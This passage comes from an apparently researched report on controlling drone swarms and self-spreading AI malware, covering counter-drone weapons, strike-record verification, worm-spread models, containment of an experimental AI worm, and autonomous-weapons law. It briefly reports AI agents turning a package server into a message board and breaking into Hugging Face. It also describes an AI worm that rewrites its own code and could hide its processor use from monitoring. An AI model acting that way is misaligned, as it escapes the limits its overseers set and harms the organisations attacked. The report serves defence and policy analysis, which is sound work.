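DJI has since replaced many of these refusals with warnings, first in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024, then in the United States on 13 January 2025. The pilot's app now shows an alert for former no-fly zones. DJI argues that operators bear the final responsibility and that authorities now have their own maps and identification rules. Warwick, in *Study Highlights Drone Remote ID Limitations*, calls the change a safety concern because DJI has so much of the market.

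Firmware that blocks a drone from entering an area needs no supervision, so it works as well for a hundred drones as for one. A warning works only if a person reacts to it, and someone in charge of a hundred drones could receive a hundred warnings at once. Replacing the block with a warning matters most for careless owners, because malicious ones could already fly drones without such firmware.

### Jamming and interception

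Jamming can stop a whole group at once if the drones need a radio link and abort their mission when they lose it. It doesn't work on drones that can finish the attack on their own or that receive their orders through a fibre-optic cable, according to Army Recognition. These cables unroll behind the drone as it flies. Ukraine has put up rotating barbed wire to cut them, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Defense firm’s EMP ‘Dragon’ weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously*.

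Defenders can also shoot drones down, usually one at a time. Tom's Hardware describes a portable Chinese laser that can supposedly disable a drone in under four seconds from up to 1,600 feet (about 490 metres). A drone at 72 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 24 seconds. If a hundred arrived together, one laser could stop about six, even if it took no time to aim. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* quotes a warning that such defences will eventually run out of interceptors or fail to re-aim in time.

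Missiles are also expensive. An attack drone worth a few thousand dollars can force a defender to fire a missile worth millions, as El Cronista's *Instead of firing pricey missiles at cheap drones* explains. In November 2026, American soldiers in Poland tested a cheaper alternative, the FD-1, a small drone that rams other drones. The US Army has not said how many targets the FD-1 hit. Each one needs a soldier to steer it through a live camera feed, so a defender would need many pilots to fight a swarm that may have only one operator.

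Defenders have to detect and identify drones before they can shoot at them. In August 2026, Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard of NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, said that American bases were "ill-equipped" against swarms and lacked the necessary sensors. He also said that NORAD could not make decisions fast enough (Athrappully, 2026, *War Department Expands Use Of High-Energy Laser And Microwave Capabilities*).

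Two incidents in Texas show that officials can struggle to identify even a single flying object. In February 2026, US border officials fired a laser at what they took for a threatening drone. The object may have been a party balloon. The FAA, which nobody had consulted, closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Two weeks later, the military shot down a drone that turned out to belong to the border agency. Scoles (2026) describes both incidents in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*.

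### Microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon sends out a burst of radio energy that disrupts the electronics of every drone in its beam, so it can stop several at once, whether or not they have a radio link. Chomsky reports in *Epirus tests high-power microwave system against fibre-optic guided drones* that the American company Epirus used one in December 2025 to disable a drone guided by fibre-optic cable.

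The largest results come from the manufacturers. Epirus (2025) reports that its Leonidas disabled all 61 drones flown against it in Indiana in August 2025, 49 of them with a single pulse. Military observers watched, and Axios said it was the only news outlet invited, according to Unmanned Airspace. In November 2026 the Turkish company Aselsan claimed to have brought down 51 drones at once, which its chief executive called a world first. It staged the demonstration for its 51st anniversary, according to Yeni Şafak's *Aselsan says Ejderha took down 51 drones with electromagnetic waves* (2026), so 51 was probably not the most the weapon could handle.

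Reported military tests have involved smaller groups. In June 2026, a US Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down a swarm of 12 drones in New Mexico, Scoles reports. British soldiers used a similar weapon to stop two swarms in one engagement and more than 100 drones across all trials, according to *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, published by DE&S, the defence ministry's purchasing body. Army Technology describes a single swarm of up to 100, but seems to have misread that total. In April 2026, Thales used a radio frequency weapon to bring down 80 small drones in England, one at a time. A company representative confirmed that it had not tested the weapon against a swarm, according to Barton (2026) in *Thales tests RapidDestroyer radio frequency weapon against quadcopters*.

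These demonstrations are good evidence that one pulse can disable dozens of drones that are close together, but weaker evidence of how the weapons would perform against an enemy who chooses when and from where to attack. Epirus arranged its event for spectators and held it within the range limits of the site. When two groups of three drones approached from opposite sides, Leonidas disabled one group and then turned to the other. It would presumably have to aim separately in each direction if a hundred drones came from ten directions. Army Technology gives the British weapon's range as one kilometre, so it would have 50 seconds to disable drones approaching at 72 kilometres an hour.

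Independent results are scarce. Defense Daily's *In Recent DoD Counter-Drone Demo With HPM Systems* reports that an earlier Pentagon comparison in Arizona of three microwave weapons, including Leonidas, found varying degrees of success. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has published little even about more conventional defences. Its *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2* credits one new Army air defence system with "some capability" and leaves the details to a classified report.

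Few microwave weapons have been deployed. Epirus has three first-generation prototypes in US Central Command's region, which includes the Middle East, according to Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Unveils Prototype High Power Microwave System For Killing Drone Swarms*. BAE has built one prototype. In October 2026, the Pentagon chose three lasers and one microwave weapon for a pilot programme that will use five bases in the United States.

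The table compares all these mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Too many drones to watch | Lost link | Malicious owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort order | Stops them all, if someone knows to send it | Fails | Useless to outsiders |
| Lost-link behaviour | Works, since each drone follows its own rule | Works, unless the rule is to carry on | Fails; the owner chooses the rule |
| Limits set before launch | Work for what a drone can measure, such as time | Work, but nobody can update them | Fail; the owner sets them |
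| Registration and Remote ID | Identify drones but don't stop them | Work at short range | Fail if the owner doesn't broadcast |
| No-fly limits in firmware | Work if the drone refuses to enter; a warning needs a person | Work if the drone knows its position | Weak |
| Jamming | Works on drones that need a radio link | Fails if the drones carry on | Works only if the drones need a radio link |
| Interception one by one | Fails once there are too many | Works | Works |
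| Microwave weapons | Up to 51 at once, by a maker's count | Work | Work |

### Records of who approved a strike

Even a defender who brings down every drone may not learn whether a person chose the targets. Two drones can look identical when only one of them needs an operator's approval, and an army can change the software as soon as an inspector leaves. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, therefore proposed that inspectors check strikes afterwards. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes how this could support a treaty that required human control of every attack:

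1. The operator's console records the video the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who the operator and commander were. The weapon records when it fired.
2. Software computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The console sends its hash and the time to the weapon, which stores them as evidence that the two were in contact.
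4. An international body collects the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, inspectors ask for the records of certain strikes, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. They compute the hashes again and compare them with the ones they hold.

The army reveals no secrets during the fighting and cannot change a record later without the inspectors noticing. Altmann points out that armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, so the extra cost would be small.

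A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record, but not that the operator thought about the decision. An army could have someone press a button whenever the software proposed a target. The times in the records would help expose this. If a proper decision takes 12 seconds, one person needs 20 minutes to approve a hundred targets, so a record of a hundred approvals by one person in one minute would show that nobody had checked them properly. Altmann suggests looking for similar signs from outside, such as a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the army could plausibly have operators for.

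Drones that explode on impact are harder to monitor because they destroy their own records. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the console just before they attack. But a jammed drone can't do this, so an honest army might have the same gaps in its records as one that let its drones choose their targets. Altmann acknowledges that more work is needed on the rules for such weapons and on how a government might cheat. Since most small attack drones explode on impact, the scheme is not yet ready for swarms.

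Wreckage could provide some evidence of whether a drone was acting without human control. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that a drone with no means of receiving orders almost certainly was, while one without a chip suited to AI probably was not. He also suggests measuring whether drones reacted faster than people could. For many drones, though, the evidence will be unclear. A drone with terminal guidance has both a radio and the computing power to steer itself, so its wreckage looks much the same whether a person or the drone chose the target.

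In the depot example, even a perfect record might leave out the most important fact, which is that nobody could have called off the drones for more than eleven minutes before they struck. It would show that a commander approved the depot as a target before launch, in good faith and on the information available. Inspectors would see the gap if the record also included the time of the last contact.

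## Ways to detect and stop self-spreading malware

How people can stop a worm depends on how much time they have. At first, each infected machine infects others at a roughly constant rate, and the new copies do the same. Growth slows when most of the machines that the worm tries already have it. The logistic model describes both stages:

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

Here *i* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and β is the number of machines that one copy would infect per second if all the others were still uninfected. While *i* is small, the number of infected machines doubles about every 0.69/β seconds (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

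### From seconds to days

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Slammer fitted into a single packet of data, which it sent to random internet addresses without waiting for replies. It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

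With that doubling time, the model predicts that a worm starting on one machine would infect half of 75,000 machines in 2 minutes 18 seconds and 90% in 2 minutes 45 seconds. Slammer took longer because, after about three minutes, its own traffic had filled many of the connections it needed.

The researchers' other measurements roughly support the 8.5-second doubling time. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. If 75,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, a copy would find one about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. There may have been more vulnerable machines, which would make the doubling time shorter. The researchers' estimate that each copy infected seven machines a minute is probably too high, because it would mean doubling every 5.9 seconds.

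Within an hour, many network operators had blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Slammer carried no destructive code, yet its traffic disrupted emergency call terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and some of Bank of America's cash machines, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues' *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003).

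In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to find how quickly defenders would have to react to contain Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 web servers in 2001. The reaction time includes detecting the worm, alerting every network and switching on the defence. They counted the worm as contained if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, it infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

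In simulations of the Code Red worm, networks that blocked the address of each infected machine had to do so within 20 minutes of infection to contain the worm. Each copy took about 20 minutes on average to find a victim, so faster blocking usually cut it off before it could make another. Networks that blocked a pattern in the worm's code had two hours, because one pattern identifies every copy. For a worm that tried addresses a hundred times as fast as Code Red, even pattern blocking had to start within two minutes.

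These results assume that every network takes part. When only the hundred largest internet providers took part, they could block 99.7% of the paths between networks. But a worm ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted, because it kept spreading along the remaining paths.

The AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested in Toronto was far slower. It copied itself to about 20 machines in seven days, or one every eight hours on average.

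| Worm | Machines infected | Time taken | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 | Most within 10 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Code Red (2001) | Almost 360,000 | 14 hours | 37 minutes |
| Toronto worm (2026) | About 20 | 7 days | About 38 hours (calculated average) |

The 38-hour figure is only a rough comparison, because the number of copies grew almost linearly at first instead of doubling. The worm was slow because it sent its model hundreds of queries for each target. It might have been even slower without the shared pool of graphics processors the researchers gave it from the start, but they expect better hardware and models to shorten these times.

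If a worm makes one new copy every eight hours, a security team that knew what to look for could isolate infected machines by hand. For now, the difficulty is recognising an attack that differs between machines and working out which weakness the worm will use next.

A slow worm can still grow large if nobody removes it. Anthropic expects infections by an AI worm on household devices to double over days, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. If they doubled every three days, the worm would spread from one device to two million in about nine weeks. Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of off-brand Android TV boxes, has already infected more than two million devices.

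### Patching

A patch slows a worm by removing some of its targets. Microsoft had released one for Slammer's flaw six months before the outbreak. If the owners of half the 75,000 vulnerable machines had installed it, each copy of the worm would have taken twice as long to find a victim, and infections would have doubled every 17 seconds. In the model, the worm still reaches 90% of the unpatched machines in just over five minutes.

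Patching has to happen mostly before an outbreak. *Internet Quarantine* reports that after Code Red appeared, most owners of vulnerable computers took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands still had not fixed it six weeks later.

A company facing a worm that reasons needs many different fixes and may have less time for each. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm could use newly published flaws within hours, before most companies have installed the patch. This is plausible, because *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that a team showed in September 2025 that it could quickly reproduce hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. A company that tests every patch for two weeks before installing it would be exposed for nearly all of that time.

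A company can change a reused password, but some cheap devices are harder to fix. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that people "patch" a home router by throwing it away and buying a new one.

### Cutting network paths

Dividing a network into segments limits how far a worm can spread, even if nobody has detected it. If the Toronto researchers had split their 33 machines into three groups of 11, with no connections between the groups, the first copy would have had ten possible targets instead of 32. Real companies need some connections between segments, such as to a shared mail server, and a worm run by AI could search for them. But defenders can monitor these few connections more easily than a whole network.

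Dividing a network into segments could also cut off copies of the malware that rely on an AI model on another machine. If a company's printers cannot connect to its graphics processors, directly or through other machines, a copy on a printer cannot use a model running on those processors to plan its next attack.

Blocking a pattern in a worm's code works less well when the code changes. *Internet Quarantine* notes that if every copy were different, each would need its own pattern, and this method would be no better than blocking addresses one by one. For Code Red, that would cut the time available to respond from two hours to 20 minutes. The Toronto worm wrote different attacks for different machines, but it also copied a large program that mostly stayed the same, in which defenders might still find a usable pattern.

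The worm also left behavioural traces, such as unusual network connections and the same passwords used on many machines. Guan and colleagues see these as good targets for monitoring, but they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. A criminal might instruct the model to imitate normal traffic.

Blocking traffic can cause its own damage. Operators could block Slammer's traffic safely because few important services used the same channel. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had attacked web servers, blocking its channel might have done more harm than the worm itself.

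A milder method is to limit how many new machines each computer may contact per minute. If every computer has the limit, a worm like Code Red can spread up to ten times more slowly. The limit would probably do little against the Toronto worm, which spends its time on reasoning and contacts few machines.

### Seizing the servers

Police can disrupt malware by seizing the servers criminals use to control it. Emotet, which sent infected emails from its victims' own accounts, had infected 1.6 million systems before its takedown in January 2021, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026).

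A worm that makes its own decisions may have no command server to seize. Its author may still need a server to receive stolen data or negotiate a ransom. Seizing that server would reduce the author's profit, but the worm's copies would continue to spread.

### How a web address stopped WannaCry

Security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. He explained how he did it the next day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), published on his website, MalwareTech.

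On 12 May, Hutchins came home from lunch at about half past two and found reports of attacks on hospitals across Britain. WannaCry had been spreading since about nine that morning. Another researcher helped him get a sample. When he ran it on a test machine, it tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, so he registered it.

Hutchins routinely registered internet addresses that malware contacted, to count infected computers and look for ways to stop the malware. He had registered several thousand in the past year. He told TechCentral that 5,000 or 6,000 computers contacted his new address immediately, and 200,000 within an hour.

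Hutchins did not yet know that he had stopped the worm. A researcher at another company asked for a sample and was puzzled when it did nothing on his machine. In the early evening, one of Hutchins's colleagues examined the code and concluded that registering the address had triggered the encryption, which would have meant that Hutchins had locked the files of everyone whose computer had the worm. But a researcher elsewhere had just posted the opposite conclusion.

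Hutchins ran the sample again, and nothing happened. He then changed a setting on the test machine so that it could not reach the address, and the sample encrypted the machine's files. This confirmed that registering the address had stopped the attack.

Before doing any damage, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Hutchins thinks the author meant this check to frustrate researchers rather than to serve as an emergency stop. Some test systems answer for every web address, even ones that do not exist, so an answer suggests that a researcher is watching. After Hutchins registered the address, WannaCry got an answer on every infected computer that could reach it and shut down, as it would have on a test system.

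The web address that stopped WannaCry did not protect computers that could not reach it. On an isolated network, the check for the address would fail and WannaCry would encrypt the files. Attackers could also remove the check, as Hutchins warned at the time, or change the address. Three days later, another security company registered a second address for a new version of the malware, according to Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017).

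The original address kept working for years. According to data from Hutchins's employer, reported by TechCentral, it stopped about 100 million infection attempts. But in 2026 MalwareTech wrote that WannaCry was still trying to spread, and that the switch had stopped the ransomware but not the worm.

An AI worm might also contain a flaw that defenders can use as a kill switch. The flaw would probably be harder to find, because one test run shows only what the model did that time. The switch might also fail if the worm edited its own code, as the Toronto worm did.

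### Cutting off the model

A company that sells access to an AI model can shut down malware that depends on the model by closing the account it uses. If every copy uses the same account, this can disable them all. But the company has to find the account first, and in the 2025 spying campaign Anthropic did so only after some of the break-ins. Oesch and colleagues note that victims can use ordinary network defences to block malware's connection to an outside model, though this is awkward if the victim's staff use the same service.

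AI companies cannot shut off an open-weight model like the Toronto worm's. Guan and colleagues warn that a future worm could also use commercial models with access keys stolen from its victims. The companies could cancel those keys, causing some inconvenience to the customers who own them, but the worm could go back to its own model.

On cheap devices, a worm may still depend on a central computer. *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that in Anthropic's October 2026 test, the GLM-5.2 model that directed the copying ran on a separate server. The model has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far more than a TV box can hold. It installed a much smaller model on each device. None of the other open-weight models tested could complete the process without GLM-5.2.

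Switching off that one server would therefore have stopped the spread. Anthropic's warning that there would be no central place to shut off such a worm applies to future worms whose copies each have a capable model or share one between devices. According to Scripps News, Anthropic estimates that small models could match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026.

### Watching for unusual computing

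Running an open-weight model takes a lot of computing power, which can help reveal a hidden one. On the Toronto network, a team looking for a hidden model could have started with the five dedicated graphics-processor machines. If a company's graphics processors are usually idle at night, heavy use then is a good reason to investigate. This check works much less well at an AI company, where the processors may be busy around the clock.

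Guan and colleagues point out that a worm with full control of a machine could hide its use of the processor. Measurements from outside the machine, such as its electricity consumption, would be harder to falsify. These measurements would not help much if the model were small enough to run on an ordinary processor without attracting attention.

If malware uses a model the victim has already installed, the victim can monitor that model directly. Oesch and colleagues recommend logging every request and response, and alerting when someone asks for unusual amounts of code or uses the model at strange times. Users who don't need the model to write code could turn that function off. These measures don't work on malware that brings its own model, because it would have no reason to use the victim's.

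### Limits outside the worm's reach

The Toronto researchers had to contain a program that sometimes rewrote its own code. They ran it in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on real ones. The worm could take full control of a virtual machine, so the researchers treated no safeguard inside one as secure. They put the safeguards on the real computers, in four layers:

- A filter blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless the researchers had specifically allowed it.
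- An imitation of the internet supplied the software that the worm wanted to install, but only from a stored collection.
- Another barrier stopped the laboratory's own servers, including the one that supplied this software, from connecting to the outside.
- A cryptographic check prevented anyone from accidentally starting the worm elsewhere.

Other programs continuously checked these safeguards and repaired any that stopped working. Whatever enforces a limit on a program must be somewhere that program cannot reach.

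Companies that run AI agents can follow the same principle. The third layer is especially relevant to them because OpenAI's agents turned a server that supplied software packages into a message board before they attacked Hugging Face. Companies can also use the principle against a criminal's worm. If each computer sends its logs to a separate server, where it cannot edit them, a worm that takes over the computer cannot erase those already sent. A filter in the network equipment keeps working after a worm disables the filter on the computer.

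A criminal would not adopt this kind of containment, since a criminal's worm is meant to spread to other people's machines. Even a criminal who wanted some limits, perhaps to spare hospitals or avoid attention from the local police, would struggle to enforce them from outside, because he would control only the worm and not, as the Toronto researchers did, the hardware under every infected machine. The limits would have to be built into the worm, and the worm might remove them.

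Guan and colleagues want independent experts to review the containment of such experiments separately from the research, with minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and stop mechanisms. This would make accidents less likely, but it would apply only to people who submit to review.

### Automated defence

Moore and colleagues concluded in 2003 that defences against worms as fast as Slammer had to be automatic. Human attackers are now so fast that defences against them may also need to be automatic. In 2025, after entering a first computer, they took an average of 29 minutes to reach another one or gain higher privileges, and the fastest took 27 seconds. These figures, cited by MalwareTech, come from CrowdStrike, which sells security software.

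Software that analyses alerts faster solves only part of the problem. Someone may also have to confirm the attack, decide on a response, isolate the computer and change any stolen passwords. Hutchins says these steps can take days. If the last steps take 30 minutes, the average attacker will get away even when software detects the break-in instantly.

A simple rule without AI can automatically disconnect a computer when, for example, a program tries to copy passwords from the computer's memory. Hutchins argues that ordinary users almost never trigger such alerts by accident. He favours securing networks in advance over buying AI products that react to attacks.

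Less specific alerts cause more false alarms. Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 computers, and its security software wrongly flags one in a thousand each day. If the software automatically disconnects every computer it flags, ten healthy computers go offline daily, and one of them might hold patient records. If a real worm arrives once a year, the group will get 3,650 false alarms for every real one. An attacker who learned what triggers the alarm could also set it off to make the hospitals shut down their own systems.

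The worm's speed determines whether the hospital has to take that risk. Checking ten alarms a day at 15 minutes each takes a person two and a half hours. Manual checking would be useless against Slammer, which infected most of its victims in less time than one check takes. It is practical against a worm that makes a copy every eight hours, as long as someone is on duty at night. The hospital could also let software disconnect office laptops immediately but require a person's approval for servers.

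The evidence for AI-run defence is still weak. The Toronto network had no defences, so the experiment could not test whether AI would have detected the worm. Hutchins, of MalwareTech, found no reliable comparison of how fast AI and human attackers move through a network. He therefore describes the claim that any AI defence product would beat a real AI attacker as a hypothesis. He says most criminals have not adopted AI because the tools they can already buy are cheaper and work well.

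His evidence that AI attackers are limited is also inconclusive. He cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over a whole simulated company network in three of ten attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. He calculates that each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several people. But OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, a real company, and attackers don't have to pay for computing when a worm runs on its victims' processors.

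flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* criticises Hutchins for trusting CrowdStrike's 29-minute figure while rejecting the company's claim that attacks by AI users rose by 89%, since both come from the same customers' data. But it agrees with his conclusion that basic defences work, including separate network segments, automatic quarantine and regular password changes. These should also help against an AI worm, because the Toronto worm mostly exploited known flaws, careless settings and weak passwords.

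AI may be more useful for finding such weaknesses before an attack than for responding to a worm afterwards. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm's reasoning for this purpose. They stress that finding flaws is not enough, and call for automated ways to verify patches so that companies can install them sooner. Patches need testing even when a worm is spreading, because a bad one can take down a healthy computer.

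AFP reports that on 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a programme to provide its models and engineers to companies that supply technology and security to power grids and water systems. A useful measure of the programme's success would be how many days grid and water operators served by these companies take to patch a flaw after it becomes public.

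## Rules that require human control

The law of war applies to drones whether a person or software picks their targets. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that armies must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that is out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. No treaty adds specific rules for autonomous weapons. Such rules appear only in a US directive, proposals from the Red Cross, a declaration without legal force, and a UN draft that governments are still negotiating.

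### One approval for a hundred drones

Suppose one operator marks a square on a map, five kilometres on each side, and approves a strike by 100 drones on the military trucks inside it. The drones find the trucks and select which to attack.

Under the general law of war, this strike would probably be lawful in open country that holds only an enemy supply column, but it is harder to justify in a town. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, forbids armies to bombard several clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one. Drones that aim at each truck separately might comply, even though the operator made a single decision for the whole square.

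The protocol also requires attackers to cancel a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. In the earlier example, the officers who sent a hundred drones to the wrong depot could not have cancelled the strike because they had lost contact with the drones. It is unsettled whether an army breaks the law by launching drones it knows it may be unable to recall. Armies have long fired missiles they can't recall, but those usually fly to a target that a person chose.

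The Pentagon's rules for a weapon depend on how the operator selects targets. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as a specific group. If an operator has seen forty trucks on a road and sends drones after that column, the drones are semi-autonomous, even if software determines which truck they hit first. If the order covers any military truck in a given area, the drones are autonomous.

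The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The officials approve the weapon but not its individual strikes. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when it was released, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks.

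Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A more concrete rule requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match the operator's intentions, and otherwise to stop or get further instructions. This rule would apply to a drone that strayed out of the square, but it would not prevent a drone from attacking a civilian truck inside it.

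The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review, including those that defend bases against "saturation attacks", in which many weapons arrive at once. The exemption applies only if an operator supervises the weapons and they select only equipment, not people, as targets. A hundred interceptor drones with one operator could qualify. Their design must let the operator stop the drones before they do unacceptable damage, but no rule requires proof that one person can follow all hundred.

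The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter limits and urges states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Under the restrictions in the ICRC's 2021 position paper, the remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. States would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and people would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

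These limits would allow drones to attack armoured vehicles in an empty desert but not in a town. They would probably also forbid any attack on ordinary trucks that an army had borrowed. An overloaded operator would probably not meet the supervision requirement.

More than fifty states have endorsed the 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. They promise to test their systems, train their operators, and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans nothing and has no legal force. It would allow the hundred-drone strike, although a swarm that continued after losing its link would fit poorly with the promise about deactivation.

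The UN draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), comes from a group of government experts and describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The hundred drones fit this description, but they might not if the operator had already identified every truck. In a 2023 report, the experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. In September 2025, they were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

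| Text | Legal force | The strike on trucks in a set area | Limit on weapons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law of war | Binding | Lawful if the attacker can tell military trucks from civilian ones, avoids disproportionate harm and takes feasible precautions | None |
| US directive | Binding within the Pentagon | Allowed after senior review or with a waiver | None |
| ICRC proposals | None | Allowed only against military objects, away from civilians and under effective supervision | No number, but a limit on scale |
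| US-led declaration | None | Allowed, with testing, training and a way to deactivate the drones | None |
| UN experts' texts | None so far | Within the draft's scope, but the human control required is undefined | No number, but a limit on scale when necessary |

A fixed limit on the number of drones per person might not help much. Ten drones that each choose their own target can give a supervisor more to check than a hundred that all attack one warship. An army could also meet a limit of ten drones per person by having ten people approve the same attack. A limit on how many decisions a person may make per minute would address the problem more directly, but it would not cover decisions the army had left to software.

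### Time, information and the power to refuse

Campaigners have argued since 2013 that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

Some governments accept similar wording but read much less into it. Turkey told the UN experts that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a UN transcript. The Pentagon's directive refers to "judgment" rather than "control". The difference matters most when the communications link fails, because a commander who exercised judgment before launch can no longer control the drones.

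*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms for disaster response, argues that having a human in the loop is not enough. People must also be able to understand what the system does, contest it and answer for it. Otherwise an operator can be formally responsible but have no practical way to interrupt the system or disagree with it, and blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest the machine.

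The operator might have thirty seconds to approve the square, with a screen that shows forty symbols labelled "truck" but no pictures. Anyone who refuses has to explain to a superior why the software was wrong. A person would then have approved the strike with almost no basis for the decision. An operator with twenty minutes, recent pictures and the right to refuse without punishment would have far more control over the same drones.

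Human control in war has always been incomplete, which is one objection to requiring it. An artillery officer who orders fire on a map square does not see where each shell lands. But drones, unlike shells, search for their targets, so an officer who sends them also needs to know how well their software tells a truck from a bus. That is much harder to learn than the range of a gun.

The word "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate", as critics can point out, but the conditions for meaningful control are easier to define. A rule could set a minimum time for each decision and a maximum age for the images the operator sees, and require the drones to hold their fire when no operator responds. It would be harder to write a rule that made a junior operator feel free to refuse.

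### Two more years of talks

Governments could turn these ideas into law through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. By August 2026 the number had grown to more than 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and in October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

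The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without agreement on a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The United States and Russia have argued that existing law is enough. Supporters of new rules reply that existing law places duties on states and people, not machines, and may leave nobody accountable for what a machine does. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, although it has more immediate use for autonomous drones than almost any other country.

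The conference instead gave experts two years to write an instrument. Its president said in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that the parties will decide at the end whether the instrument is binding, non-binding or a mixture. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity. The ICRC's view seems more accurate, because any of the three opponents can still block a binding text in 2028. Armies may already have mature swarms of tens of drones by then, if the Ukrainian analysts' forecast is right.

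### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered new terms for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, a supplier, refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he said today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

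The Pentagon wanted contracts that permitted "any lawful use", and designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when the company refused. A federal court issued an injunction against the designation, according to an analysis from China's Fudan University. An appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by about 1 October, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

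President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June, says that no company may have the ability to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026) read this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

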